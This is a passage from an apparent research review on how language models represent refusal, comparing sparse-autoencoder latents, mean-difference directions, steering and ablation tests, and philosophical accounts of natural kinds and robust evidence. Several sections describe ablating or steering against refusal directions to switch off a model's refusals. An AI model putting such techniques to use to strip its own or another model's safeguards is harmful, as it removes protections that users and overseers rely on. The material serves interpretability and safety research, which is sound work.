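Joad and colleagues also compared the refusal latents with the mean-difference directions. For each prompt, they added up the decoder directions of the top-ranked latents, weighted by how strongly each latent fired, and measured the cosine between this sum and the mean-difference direction for the prompt's category. The average cosines range from 0.85 for CoCoNot's safety requests to 0.97 for humanizing requests.

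This looks like two methods agreeing, but some agreement follows from how an SAE works. Every activation equals its reconstruction plus an error $\mathbf{e}$. Averaging over refused and answered prompts and subtracting gives

$$\mathbf{r} = \sum_{j=1}^{m}\big(\bar z_j^{\,R}-\bar z_j^{\,A}\big)\,\mathbf{d}_j + \big(\bar{\mathbf{e}}^{R}-\bar{\mathbf{e}}^{A}\big),$$

where the bars denote averages. The mean difference is therefore already a sum of decoder directions, weighted by how much each latent's average differs between the two groups. Choosing latents with large differences in firing rate tends to pick out large terms of this sum, and the large terms of a sum usually resemble the whole.

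The cosines can still indicate how few latents are enough. If the terms are perpendicular, a cosine of 0.85 means the chosen latents account for 72% of the squared length of $\mathbf{r}$, and 0.97 means 94%. That would be striking for ten latents out of 16,384, but much less so for several hundred. Joad and colleagues don't state how many latents they summed.

### How large is the shared core?

The most important SAE result for the kind claim is that refusal categories share most of their highest-scoring latents. If the same latents fire for every kind of refusal, the model may have a common mechanism even though the directions differ. To test this, Joad and colleagues listed the 1,000 highest-scoring latents in Gemma for each of 11 categories, at three layers. They report that 878, 893 and 882 latents, about 5.4% of the dictionary, appear in all 11 lists. Only 7.2% to 7.5% of the dictionary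 appears in at least one list. They describe this as a core of refusal features shared by all categories, with a tail of latents specific to one or a few.

These figures can't all be right. According to the same appendix, CoCoNot's safety list shares only 787, 767 and 731 latents with the XSTest list at the three layers. Latents in the core must appear in all 11 lists, including these two, so the core can't be larger than this overlap at any layer. The totals for the tail are too small for the same reason.

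A core of 700 latents would still be large, since two random lists of 1,000 from a dictionary of this size would share about 61. But a list of 1,000 may contain many latents that have nothing to do with refusal. Only a small fraction of an SAE's latents fire on any token, and Joad and colleagues read only one token per prompt. Most latents may never fire on those tokens, and would then all tie with a score of exactly 0.

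If only 200 latents had positive scores in each category, latents tied at 0 would fill the other 800 places in each list of 1,000. Breaking ties by latent number would put nearly the same 800 in every list. The lists would then overlap heavily even if no refusal latent belonged to more than one category. The paper doesn't report how many latents had positive scores, so the size of the core is unknown.

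The overlaps also don't follow the similarities between the categories' directions. The table compares the two at the layer from which the directions come.

| Pair of categories | Cosine between directions | Latents in both lists |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, help with crimes | 0.92 | 951 |
| CoCoNot safety, help with crimes | 0.89 | 789 |
| CoCoNot safety, hate speech | 0.88 | 771 |
| Humanizing, XSTest | 0.24 | 936 |
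| Incomplete, XSTest | −0.06 | 849 |

The directions for CoCoNot's safety category and for crimes are very similar, but their lists of latents overlap less than the lists for incomplete requests and XSTest, whose directions are almost perpendicular. Joad and colleagues' explanation for such cases is that different directions combine the same latents with different weights. This may be true, but it makes the overlap less informative, because two categories could share every latent and still rely mainly on different ones.

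The published cosines suggest that the weights differ a lot. The directions for incomplete requests and XSTest are about 94 degrees apart. Their SAE versions are about 31 and 14 degrees from them, respectively, assuming those cosines also come from Gemma. The two SAE versions must then be at least 48 degrees apart, a cosine of at most 0.67.

Joad and colleagues had GPT-4 label each of the ten highest-scoring latents based on the 20 prompts that activated it most strongly. Latents common to all the settings received labels such as "Harmful content requests" and "Impossible knowledge requests". Others appeared in only one category, such as latents for harassment, transcribing audio, and exact predictions of the future. These labels mostly describe requests, so even a widely shared latent may represent something about the prompt rather than the decision to refuse it.

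GPT-4 labelled one shared latent as missing input when given prompts from all the datasets, as malware and doxxing when given only prompts about crimes, and as translating attached media when given only unsupported requests. Joad and colleagues take this as a sign that such latents have several meanings. But GPT-4 could only describe the prompts it was given, so a latent that just meant "about to refuse" would also have received a different label for each dataset. Such a latent would be evidence for the kind claim. Including prompts from the same dataset that the model under study answered would help distinguish these interpretations.

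### Separate sets, and latents that stay silent

In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) looked for latents that affect refusal in two open chat models and intervened on them across several collections of harmful requests. According to Joad and colleagues, this work found that the models encode harm and refusal as separate sets of features. This agrees with Zhao and colleagues, who computed separate harmfulness and refusal directions by subtracting averages. Because the two methods obtain directions differently, their agreement is some evidence that the distinction exists in the models rather than being created by either method.

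Yeo and colleagues also studied how earlier latents influence later ones, which could show whether harm latents activate refusal latents. They also report that refusal features help linear probes classify adversarial prompts that differ from those in the training data. This could happen if the features respond to something that ordinary and disguised harmful requests share.

A later study by Prakash and colleagues, *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (2026), suggests that refusal latents are hard to count. According to Joad and colleagues, it found "hydra" features, which stay dormant until earlier features are suppressed. Contrast-based selection would miss a latent that never fires on ordinary prompts, because its firing-rate difference is zero. Suppressing one latent at a time would also underestimate each latent's role, because another could take over. These backups don't settle whether refusal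 has more than one kind of mechanism, since they might work independently or all feed the same final step.

### How an SAE can split one thing into many

The penalty on active latents can keep a sparse autoencoder from learning a separate latent for a component that all refusals share. Suppose every refused request contains a common refusal component $\mathbf{c}$ and a component $\mathbf{s}_k$ for its subject, such as weapons or fraud, always in the same proportion. One dictionary could represent this with a refusal latent and a latent for each subject, so that two latents fire on every refused request. Another could combine the two components in a single latent for each subject, such as "refused weapons request" along $\mathbf{c}+\mathbf{s}_1$ and "refused fraud request" along $\mathbf{c}+\mathbf{s}_2$, so that only one latent fires.

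Both dictionaries reconstruct these activations perfectly, but the second needs only one active latent per request, so its sparsity penalty is $\lambda$ instead of $2\lambda$. Training therefore favours the second dictionary, which has no general refusal latent. If the components are perpendicular and equally long, any two of its latent directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5. A researcher would see several distinct refusal features in a model that has a single refusal component.

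Feature splitting is the division of a broad feature into narrower ones. Feature absorption is a related problem in which a specific latent takes over part of a general latent's activity. The example depends on the fixed proportion between refusal and subject. If the strength of refusal varied independently of the subject, the combined latents would reconstruct the activations less accurately, and a separate refusal latent might improve the reconstruction enough to justify including it.

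Splitting is more likely in larger dictionaries. In experiments by He and colleagues, 65,000-latent SAEs for attention outputs preserved the model's performance less reliably than 16,000-latent ones at the same sparsity. They suggest splitting and absorption as the cause but did not test this. In a dictionary that is too small, one latent can instead represent several different things. Joad and colleagues report overlaps for only one dictionary size, so it is unclear how many of the specialised latents in their tail would appear at a different size.

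### Dictionaries that change with the random seed

Training an SAE twice on the same data gives different dictionaries because training starts from random weights, whereas a mean difference computed from the same prompts is always the same vector. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared SAEs that differed only in the random seed that sets these weights. For SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on one part of Llama 3 8B, 30% of the features were shared across seeds. The problem also appeared in other layers, models, datasets and types of SAE, though its severity varied with the type.

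Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up a model's activations rather than a complete list of the features the model uses. If refusal latents were no more stable than average, only about three of a category's top ten would have a counterpart in a second SAE.

SAE features that strongly affect refusal may well be more stable across training runs than the average feature, though some of the more specialised ones could be unstable. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated how likely each feature is to have a similar counterpart in an independently trained SAE. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict text. The unstable ones had little individual effect and mostly responded to rare surface patterns.

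SAE latents that change between training seeds can still reflect something real. Suppose activations vary within a plane that has no preferred axes. One SAE might have latents at 0, 120 and 240 degrees in that plane, and another might have them at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Every latent in the first SAE is at least 60 degrees from every latent in the second, so none of them match individually, even though both sets span the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues demonstrated this kind of failure with artificial data, where SAEs recovered the correct subspace but divided it differently with each seed.

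The number of refusal latents is therefore a poor estimate of how many parts refusal has. The subspace they span is a better candidate. Researchers could check it by training several SAEs on the same model, selecting refusal latents from each, and comparing the subspaces. Neither seed study examined refusal latents specifically.

### What a firing-rate difference leaves unknown

A latent can fire far more often on refused prompts without affecting refusal. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that scores computed from activations and outputs generally can't determine what an intervention will do. Their result covers correlations, probe coefficients and differences between class averages, such as the difference in firing rate.

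The proof compares two hypothetical models. Let $F(\mathbf{x})$ be the output score that one model computes from activation $\mathbf{x}$, and define a second model by

$$F'(\mathbf{x}) = F(\mathbf{x}) + \boldsymbol{\zeta}\cdot(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{x}_1),$$

where $\mathbf{x}_1$ is one of the observed activations and $\boldsymbol{\zeta}$ is perpendicular to every difference between observed activations. The extra term is zero on all the observed prompts, so both models give identical data and identical scores. But adding a vector $\mathbf{v}$ changes the second model's output by an extra $\mathbf{v}\cdot\boldsymbol{\zeta}$. Unless $\mathbf{v}$ lies entirely within the span of the observed differences, that extra amount can be any number, positive or negative.

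With 64 prompts, the observed differences span at most 63 of Gemma's more than 3,500 dimensions, so a decoder direction almost certainly lies partly outside that span. The theorem only rules out learning the effect from the scores alone. Researchers also have the model, so they can learn the effect by computing gradients or running the intervention.

Guo and colleagues measured how much this matters in GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, using tasks such as naming capitals and doing arithmetic. In one example, Gemma completes a sentence about the language spoken in Turkey. Removing the latent with the highest discovery score barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the one ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing the overall results, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

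Guo and colleagues compared gradients and linear probes as ways to predict how removing a single latent changes the output. Overall, where removal had any effect, gradients predicted the direction of the effect correctly in 91% to 97% of cases, against 17% to 35% for linear probes. The comparison is somewhat harsh on the probes, which read only the last token. Many of the removed latents never fire there, so the probe predicts no change, which the researchers counted as an error. In most combinations of model and task, latents chosen by gradient also had larger effects on new prompts than latents chosen by differences between class averages.

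Jørgensen and Hansen report a more encouraging result. They matched Gemma latents to topic tags on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, by how well each latent's firing predicted a tag. Many of these latents made the model write about the matching topic, even when they were selected without any information about their effects on output.

The two findings are compatible because a score can be a good guide in practice without guaranteeing anything. Topics may also be an easy case. A latent that fires on text about baseball can plausibly help the model produce more text about baseball. Refusal is different because the request and the reply are about different things, and there is no obvious reason why a latent that detects requests for malware would help produce an apology. Joad and colleagues' steering results show that some of their latents affect refusal, but they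 steered with averages, so the results can't show which ones.

### SAEs against simpler ways of steering

If SAE latents were closer to the units a model really uses, one might expect them to steer it better than cruder vectors. Wu and colleagues tested this in 2025 with AxBench, a benchmark that asks models to follow ordinary instructions while steering them towards a concept. A language model rates each reply from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean

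$$\frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{a}+\dfrac{1}{b}+\dfrac{1}{c}},$$

which is 0 if any of the three ratings is 0. Steering that introduces the concept but ruins the text therefore earns nothing.

According to Jørgensen and Hansen, SAEs did worse than simple baselines on AxBench, and asking the model to include the concept worked far better than any intervention. They argue that the test was unfair to SAEs because it relied on existing machine-written descriptions of the latents, which may be wrong, and used one steering strength for all of them. They instead used labels from their Stack Exchange matching and chose a strength for each latent.

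With these changes, SAE steering for several of the forums came close to AxBench's published score for LoRA, a method that trains a small set of extra weights, but still scored below prompting. The comparison with LoRA is inexact because its score comes from AxBench's original concepts. Prompting did better on the Stack Exchange topics than on those concepts, and LoRA might have too, since the topics may be simpler. Jørgensen and Hansen also selected the topics for which the SAE had a good latent, which gave it an advantage.

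The improvement, like the refusal studies, depended on labelled data at the selection stage. Even good steering would be weak evidence that a latent is a natural unit of the model. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves call feature steering "controlled damage".

Neither AxBench nor the reply, as Jørgensen and Hansen describe them, concerns refusal. The closest comparison comes from Joad and colleagues, who steered Gemma with mean-difference directions and ten-latent vectors on a test of 200 prompts. With the mean-difference directions at the weakest strength, Gemma behaved correctly on 83% to 87% of prompts, refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. With the ten-latent vectors, it did so on at most 64% at any strength. But part of the gap comes from the unexplained drop in refusals of harmless prompts in the mean-difference experiment. Testing both methods from the same measured baseline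 would show whether the mean difference steers refusal better.

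## Tests at activation values that ordinary prompts produce

Researchers usually test a refusal direction by steering, whether they found it with difference-in-means, a probe, optimisation or a sparse autoencoder. Steering can push activations to values that no ordinary prompt produces, and the model may respond to those values through computations that play no part in its normal refusals. An experimenter would then be able to control refusal with a direction that the model doesn't use to refuse.

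### Leaving the natural range

The natural range of a projection is the range of values it takes on unedited prompts. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the projections on the difference-in-means direction are 2.0 and 3.6 for the harmless prompts and 7.6 and 8.0 for the harmful prompts, so the natural range is 2.0 to 8.0. Both standard tests move projections outside this range. Adding the full difference to the harmless activation (2, 3) raises its projection from 3.6 to 8.6, and ablation sets every projection to 0.

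*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that ablation doesn't guarantee that the activation ends up at a meaningful value. In one model, ablation produced nonsense.

An experimenter can avoid this by setting the projection to a chosen value $q$:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + (q - \mathbf{x}\cdot\hat{\mathbf{r}})\,\hat{\mathbf{r}}.$$

Ablation is the case $q=0$. Choosing $q=7.8$, the harmful average in the example, gives a harmless prompt the projection of a typical harmful one.

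Some steering vectors change activations far more than ordinary prompts do. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) studied one vector that makes a Qwen model put verbs into the past tense and another that makes a Llama model translate English into Spanish. They compared each vector's length with the size of the activation change between a prompt with scrambled worked examples and one with correct examples. The vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical change. At full length, they produced 54% and 82% of the effect of copying in activations from the correct prompt at the steered layer and all later ones. When shortened to the typical length of that change, they produced less than 2%.

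These tasks don't involve refusal, and Shih and colleagues picked settings where steering worked well, so the results don't show how common the problem is. Copying in the activation from the correct prompt at the steered layer alone also had almost no effect. The model may not store the task at that one place, in which case no edit of natural size there could have worked.

### Installation, removal and rescue

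*Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) proposes tests that set a feature, such as a projection or an SAE latent, only to values recorded on real prompts. The tests measure sufficiency, which is how well the feature's natural values reproduce a behaviour, and use, which is how much the behaviour depends on the feature.

Each test needs pairs of prompts. The target prompt $c_1$ tends to produce the behaviour, and the comparison prompt $c_0$ is similar but produces it less often. Let $Z_1$ and $Z_0$ be the feature's natural values on the two prompts, and let $Y(c,z)$ record whether the behaviour occurs on prompt $c$ when the feature has the value $z$. The natural contrast is the difference without any edit:

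$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[Y(c_1,Z_1)-Y(c_0,Z_0)\big].$$

Installation copies the target's value into the comparison prompt, and removal copies the comparison's value into the target prompt. Che and Li express both effects as fractions of the natural contrast:

$$\rho_{\text{install}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[Y(c_0,Z_1)-Y(c_0,Z_0)\big]}{\Delta}, \qquad \rho_{\text{remove}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[Y(c_1,Z_1)-Y(c_1,Z_0)\big]}{\Delta}.$$

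Suppose a model refuses 80% of target prompts and 20% of comparison prompts, a contrast of 60 percentage points. Installation scores 0.5 if it raises the comparison rate to 50%, and removal scores 0.1 if it lowers the target rate to 74%.

Downstream rescue takes two steps. The experimenter first edits the target prompt's activations early in the network, which changes both the feature and the behaviour, then restores the feature to its natural value further on while the early edit stays in place. With $Y_U$ for the behaviour after the early edit and $Y_{U+R}$ for the behaviour after restoration, the score is the fraction of the damage that restoration repairs:

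$$\rho_{\text{rescue}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[Y_{U+R}-Y_U\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[Y(c_1,Z_1)-Y_U\big]}.$$

Installation measures sufficiency, while removal and rescue measure use. Che and Li take the larger of the removal and rescue scores because either test can miss use. Removal can miss it when several parts of a model carry the same information, since removing one changes little, but restoring one may bring the behaviour back. Rescue can miss it when the behaviour needs several parts together, since restoring one does little, but removing one can stop the behaviour.

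### The refusal direction at natural values

Che and Li used a refusal direction as a positive control, to check that an edit within the natural range can have a clear effect. They computed it in Gemma 2 2B with the method of Arditi and colleagues but a different contrast set. The two prompts in each pair differed only in an instruction to answer or to refuse, so the pairs don't mix harm with refusal as the usual contrast set does. But the direction may partly reflect the wording of the instruction, and the results may not apply to refusals of dangerous requests.

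The table shows the changes in refusal rate, each measured on 100 prompts.

| Edit to the projection | Where | Change in refusal (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set to the average for refused prompts | One layer, one token | +29 | 18 to 39 |
| Set to the average for answered prompts | One layer, one token | −6 | −11 to −2 |
| Set to zero | One layer, one token | −5 | −10 to −1 |
| Set to zero (ablation) | Every layer and token | −45 | −55 to −35 |

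Setting the projection at a single place to a value typical of refusals raises the model's refusal rate by 29 points. This is good evidence that the direction controls refusal, and its effect doesn't depend on extreme values. The original addition experiments didn't establish this, because they didn't limit the projection to values seen on ordinary prompts.

Removal at the same place lowers refusal by only 6 points. The gap between 6 and 45 comes mainly from where the edit applies, because setting the projection to zero at one place has nearly the same effect as setting it to the answered average. So refusal seems to depend on the direction at many layers and tokens. One possible reason is that later layers can pick up the refusal signal again from earlier tokens, which would restore what a single edit removed.

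The 45-point drop is weaker evidence about the range of values that ordinary prompts produce, since zero may lie outside that range at some layers and tokens. Editing every activation could also disturb other computations that refusal depends on.

### Admitting ignorance is easy to steer

Most of Che and Li's experiments concern a different behaviour, which they call knowledge abstention: a model doesn't answer a factual question because, for example, it lacks the information or doesn't recognise the name. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had found one SAE latent in Gemma 2 2B that fires on unfamiliar names, such as an invented basketball player's, and another that fires on familiar ones. Steering with the unknown-entity latent made the model decline almost every question about unknown entities.

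Ferrando and colleagues explicitly excluded safety-based refusals. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports separate directions for knowledge-based and safety-based refusals, and steering with each direction affects the reasons a model gives as well as how often it refuses. A result about admitting ignorance therefore doesn't automatically apply to refusing harmful requests.

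Che and Li repeated the published steering on 400 questions about unknown entities, and abstention rose from 33% to 79%. They then edited the latent only at the last token of the name, on 400 new questions. On unedited prompts, the latent never exceeded 32. Setting it to 15.5, which is high but within its natural range, raised abstention by 1.5 points, with an interval that includes zero. Setting it to about 118, the value that the published steering reaches, raised abstention by 12 points.

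The fair comparison is between the 1.5-point and 12-point results, because they differ only in the activation value. The 46-point increase came from steering several tokens, and its size also depends on how one counts abstentions. Searching for stock phrases, as the original study did, gives a steered rate of 92% instead of 79%.

Swapping values between 148 matched pairs of questions also had small effects. The unknown-entity latent scored 0.12 for installation and 0.07 for removal, and the known-entity latent scored 0.05 and 0.20. The intervals are wide (the unknown-entity latent's installation score could be as high as 0.34), so the latents may still contribute something.

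Another experiment tested whether the activation at the edited location contains the relevant information. Over 500 pairs, Gemma's accuracy was 11.2 points higher when questions used an entity's common name ("Battlefield Play4Free") instead of a rare one ("BFP4F"). Copying the whole activation from the common-name prompt into the rare-name prompt recovered 10.6 points, which shows that the activation contains the information. Copying only the known-entity latent's value recovered none, so this latent doesn't carry it.

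Gemma's behavior may still depend on these latents' directions despite the weak removal scores. When Ferrando and colleagues removed the unknown-entity direction throughout the model, abstention fell sharply. As with the refusal direction, an edit at one place may greatly understate how much the model's behavior depends on a direction.

### Opposite patterns from the same calculation

The effects could be small because the model represents familiarity in some way that the SAE latents don't capture. Che and Li therefore subtracted the average activation on known entities from the average on unknown ones, and tested the resulting directions in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. The table shows how many questions each model declined to answer, out of 400 for Llama and 148 for Gemma.

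| Question and edit | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Known entity, no edit | 120 (30%) | 45 (30%) |
| Known entity, value from an unknown one (installation) | 280 (70%) | 56 (38%) |
| Unknown entity, no edit | 299 (75%) | 86 (58%) |
| Unknown entity, value from a known one (removal) | 287 (72%) | 61 (41%) |
| Unknown entity, early edit | 249 (62%) | 64 (43%) |
| Unknown entity, early edit, then restoration | 262 (66%) | 66 (45%) |

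In Llama, the natural contrast is 179 questions. Installation adds 160, a score of 0.89, while removal takes away only 12, a score of 0.07. The pattern is reversed in Gemma, where installation scores 0.27 and removal scores 0.61. Rescue is weak in both models, scoring 0.26 in Llama and 0.09 in Gemma.

Llama looks more like a model with two separate routes to abstention, either of which is enough, and Gemma more like one that needs two conditions together. But Llama's rescue score is low, and with two separate routes it should be high, because restoring either one should bring abstention back. The early edit may also have changed something else that abstention needs.

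Whatever the explanation, the same subtraction on the same kind of contrast produced vectors with very different roles in the two models. Only the interventions show whether the activation value along the vector on ordinary prompts is enough for the behaviour, needed for it, or neither.

### What a natural value leaves open

A feature may have a low removal score even though the model normally uses it, because backup pathways, like the "hydra" features mentioned earlier, can compensate for its removal.

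The results also depend on how the experimenter writes the value into the model. Che and Li tested 147 SAE features that track whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural in Pythia-70M, a very small language model. When they wrote the values in through the SAE's decoder directions, the features scored 0.95 for installation and removal and 0.88 for rescue, so the tests can give high scores for both sufficiency and use. A second procedure matched the requested feature values far more exactly, but installation fell to 0.80 and rescue to 0.56. Later layers take the residual stream as input, not the SAE's list of latents, and the two procedures change the residual stream differently.

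Setting one feature to a natural value can still create an unnatural combination of features, because the rest of the activation comes from a different prompt. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that common interventions produce activations outside the natural distribution. These activations are sometimes harmless, but they can also trigger hidden pathways that the model doesn't otherwise use.

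Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways stayed inactive on all the test prompts, so the researchers knew which successful edits depended on them. They tested whether those edits left activations unusually far from natural ones. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", distance from the nearest natural activation was worse than chance at identifying them in all four models. Edits that worked through a planted pathway tended to leave activations closer to natural ones than the other edits did.

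An edit can therefore produce ordinary activation values where the experimenter makes it and still act through a pathway the model never normally uses. It is less clear how often this happens in models without planted pathways. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits relied on later units being outside their natural range. For one type of optimised edit in Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30%. Liu and Chen didn't test refusal.

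Tracing an edit's effects through the network doesn't solve this problem. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) isolates a small set of connections that carries most of the effect of steering against refusal, but doesn't show that it is the only circuit for natural refusals. The same caution applies to the shared circuit that Cheng and colleagues found for three refusal vectors.

Finally, Che and Li didn't run the full set of tests on refusal itself. They report no rescue test for it, and they give its results as changes in percentage points, not as fractions of a natural contrast. So the 29 points could be most of the natural difference between refused and answered prompts or a modest part of it.

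### Steered states that no prompt reaches

Steering takes a model into internal states that no prompt can reproduce exactly, according to a proof by Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*. A model accepts a limited number of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so the number of possible prompts is finite, and each prompt produces one activation at a given layer and token. These activations are isolated points in a continuous space. A prompt could reproduce a steered state only if adding the steering vector to one of these points landed exactly on another.

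The proof considers the squared distance between a steered activation and the activation from some other prompt, as a function of the model's weights $\Theta$:

$$g(\Theta) = \lVert \mathbf{x}_{\text{steered}}(\Theta)-\mathbf{x}_{\text{other}}(\Theta)\rVert^2.$$

For networks built from sufficiently smooth functions, $g$ is either zero for every choice of weights or zero only on a set of weights with probability zero. Mishra and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing weights for which $g$ is nonzero. They extend the result to trained models and to difference-in-means vectors computed from at least two prompts per group. With one prompt per group, adding the difference to the harmless activation could reproduce the harmful activation.

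The theorem covers only exact matches, so a steered activation that differs from a natural one by a billionth still counts as unreachable, even if its effects are ordinary. The same reasoning would probably apply to Che and Li's natural-value edits. A steering result is therefore not an artefact just because the steered activation is unreachable in this sense. The theorem also ignores the fact that real computers round numbers.

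The distance between steered and natural activations matters more. Mishra and colleagues examined it in three small chat models, using ten prompts for each steering vector. They searched, token by token, for a prompt that would produce a given activation. The search recovered the original prompt from natural activations but failed at the first token for steered ones, which were far from the activations of every candidate token. The nearest tokens were still usually those of the original prompt, so steering had changed the model's behaviour without bringing its activations close to those of any other prompt the search considered. Mishra and colleagues conclude that turning off refusal by changing a model's activations doesn't show that any prompt could do the same.

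*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice et al., 2026) gives a reason to think that steered refusals can still resemble natural ones. The paper describes basins, which are regions of activation space where a model's layers pull nearby activations together. In Llama 3 8B, activations from a natural refusal fell into one basin along the refusal direction, and those from a normal answer fell into another. When the activation for only the first token of a reply to a harmless question was moved into the refusal basin, the model refused, and the activations for the following tokens tended to stay in that basin without further steering. So an activation that no prompt produces exactly may still lie in the region that natural refusals occupy. For refusal, this evidence consists of maps for one harmless and one harmful question. The paper's only large-scale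 measurements of the effect of steering into basins are for switching between languages.

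## When agreement between methods supports a claim about kinds

Whether refusal is one kind of thing depends partly on what counts as a kind, which philosophers of science have debated for species, genes and social categories. So even a clean test of whether a direction controls refusal, using only activation values that ordinary prompts produce, would not settle the question. Philosophers have also asked when agreement between methods is good evidence. That matters here because difference-in-means, probes, optimisation and sparse autoencoders all find directions that affect refusal, but these methods have much in common.

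### Kinds as clusters of properties

*Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds* (Boyd, 1991) describes many natural kinds as homeostatic property clusters, whose members tend to share a set of properties because one or more mechanisms keep those properties together. The standard example is a species. Its members resemble one another in anatomy, physiology and behaviour, and in species that reproduce sexually, interbreeding helps to maintain the resemblance. Even so, some members lack some of the properties, and some populations lie on the border between two species. Refusal could therefore be a kind even if its boundaries are unclear.

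Boyd ties kinds to prediction and explanation. People can define "fish fork" largely as they please, but the definition of "gene" has to follow the causes that biologists discover. Being legally married in New York State is a mixture, since it involves consent, which is psychological, and properly ordained clergy, which is largely a matter of convention. Refusal also looks like a mixture, because a developer's policy determines which requests a model should decline, but only experiments can show what happens inside the model when it declines.

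On this account, refusals form a kind only if we can learn about some of them by studying others. A direction computed from refusals about weapons, for example, should also control refusals about fraud, and ideally refusals to transcribe a recording. Something must also explain why the refusals are alike, but the explanation need not lie inside the model. Members of a species, for instance, are alike partly because they interbreed, which is a relation between animals. If a developer trains a model to decline in the same few phrases whatever the reason, its refusals will resemble one another even if the model has learned a separate mechanism for each reason. Refusals might then form a kind in Boyd's sense because of their common training, while the kind claim, which is about the inside of the model, would be false.

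Hacking (1991), in *On Boyd*, welcomes the theory of clusters but resists extending natural kinds to human kinds. As Boyd reports the worry, classifying people changes how they see themselves and behave, which changes what the classification describes. Classifying replies as refusals has a similar effect, because developers train models on those labels, which changes what later models refuse. Boyd answers that social practices affect the world only through ordinary causes. Training is one such cause. It may produce different mechanisms in different models, but there is still a fact about which mechanism it produced in each.

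Craver (2009) raises a harder problem for the kind claim in *Mechanisms and natural kinds*, arguing that convention plays a part in deciding which mechanisms define a kind, when two mechanisms are of the same type, and where one mechanism ends and another begins. If the mechanism of refusal starts when the model detects danger, then refusing to explain a weapon and refusing to transcribe a recording involve different mechanisms. If it starts at the last step before the reply, the two refusals may involve the same mechanism. Someone checking whether safety training worked has reason to include the detection of danger, while someone predicting whether a model will answer may care only about the last step.

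Craver therefore doubts that the cluster theory can settle disputes about which kinds a science should recognise. This is only a limited problem for refusal, because interests can influence where researchers draw the boundary but can't create a step common to the two refusals if none exists. Magnus (2014) cautions in *NK≠HPC* that being such a cluster is neither necessary nor sufficient for being a natural kind, so failing Boyd's test would count against refusal being a natural kind without ruling it out.

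### When several methods are better than one

In *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, Wimsatt (1981) calls a result robust if several independent methods produce it. People trust that a table has edges because sight and touch put them in the same place, and few illusions would fool both senses in the same way.

The argument has a simple mathematical form. If each of $m$ methods has a probability $p_0$ of misleading the researcher, and the failures are independent, the probability that they all mislead is

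$$p_0^m.$$

With four methods and a 20% chance of failure for each, this is 0.16%. But suppose the methods also share an assumption that is false with probability $q$, and that misleads all of them when it is false. The probability becomes

$$q + (1-q)\,p_0^m,$$

which is about 10% if $q$ is 10%. More methods can't bring it below $q$. Nor is this the probability that a claim is false once the methods agree on it, which also depends on how plausible the claim was beforehand.

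Wimsatt gives an example from evolutionary biology of methods that agreed because of what they shared. Group selection is the idea that a trait can spread because it benefits a whole group. Twelve mathematical models of group selection differed in many assumptions, but nearly all implied that it should rarely matter. Then Michael Wade found a strong effect of group selection in experiments with flour beetles. He went back to the models and found five unrealistic assumptions that each worked against group selection. Every model made at least three of them, and five models made all five.

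Agreement can also come from a method that gives much the same answer whatever it measures. Wimsatt therefore endorses a further requirement from the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske, that methods should give different results for different things. The number of INLP directions does not meet this requirement. Malik and ElSherief found 22 directions in Llama both for an assistant told to refuse and for one told to write in capitals.

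Stegenga (*Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance*, 2009) accepts that independent methods can strengthen a conclusion but thinks philosophers rely on them too easily. Researchers often calibrate a new technique against an old one, so the two are less independent than they look. Several ways of preparing samples for the electron microscope once showed a structure that biologists now consider an artefact, although historians and philosophers dispute what the case shows. Learned refusal directions have a calibration problem too, because Wollschläger and colleagues used the difference-in-means direction to generate the target replies.

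For Stegenga, the greater difficulty is that methods usually disagree. Clinical experience suggested that influenza spreads by contact, while mathematical models and some experiments suggested it spreads through the air. British health officials appealed to the "balance of evidence" without explaining how they had weighed it. Stegenga distinguishes inconsistent results, which contradict each other, from incongruous ones, which researchers can't compare without further assumptions.

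Most counts of refusal directions cannot be compared directly, because the methods count different things. A cone dimension is a perpendicular vector that the researcher asked for, an INLP direction is the result of one round of training, and an SAE latent is an entry in a dictionary. Finding five of one and 22 of another is therefore not a contradiction.

The results from adding and ablating Joad and colleagues' directions look more like a real inconsistency. Adding a direction strongly has similar effects for most categories, which suggests one mechanism, but ablating a mixed direction affects some kinds of refusal much more than others. Stegenga argues that scientists lack general rules for choosing between results like these. Here, though, ablation deserves more weight, because extra strength can make up for a direction's poor alignment when it is added but not when it is ablated.

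### What the four methods have in common

The table applies these standards to four ways of finding refusal directions. The second column lists the number of directions, the contrast and the measure of success, in that order.

| Method | Fixed in advance | Could have come out otherwise | Shared with the other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | One direction at each layer and token; harmful against harmless requests; refusal phrases and a safety classifier | Adding or ablating the direction might not have changed refusal, as with Ivanova's Bashkir direction on English requests | The contrast between harmful and harmless requests |
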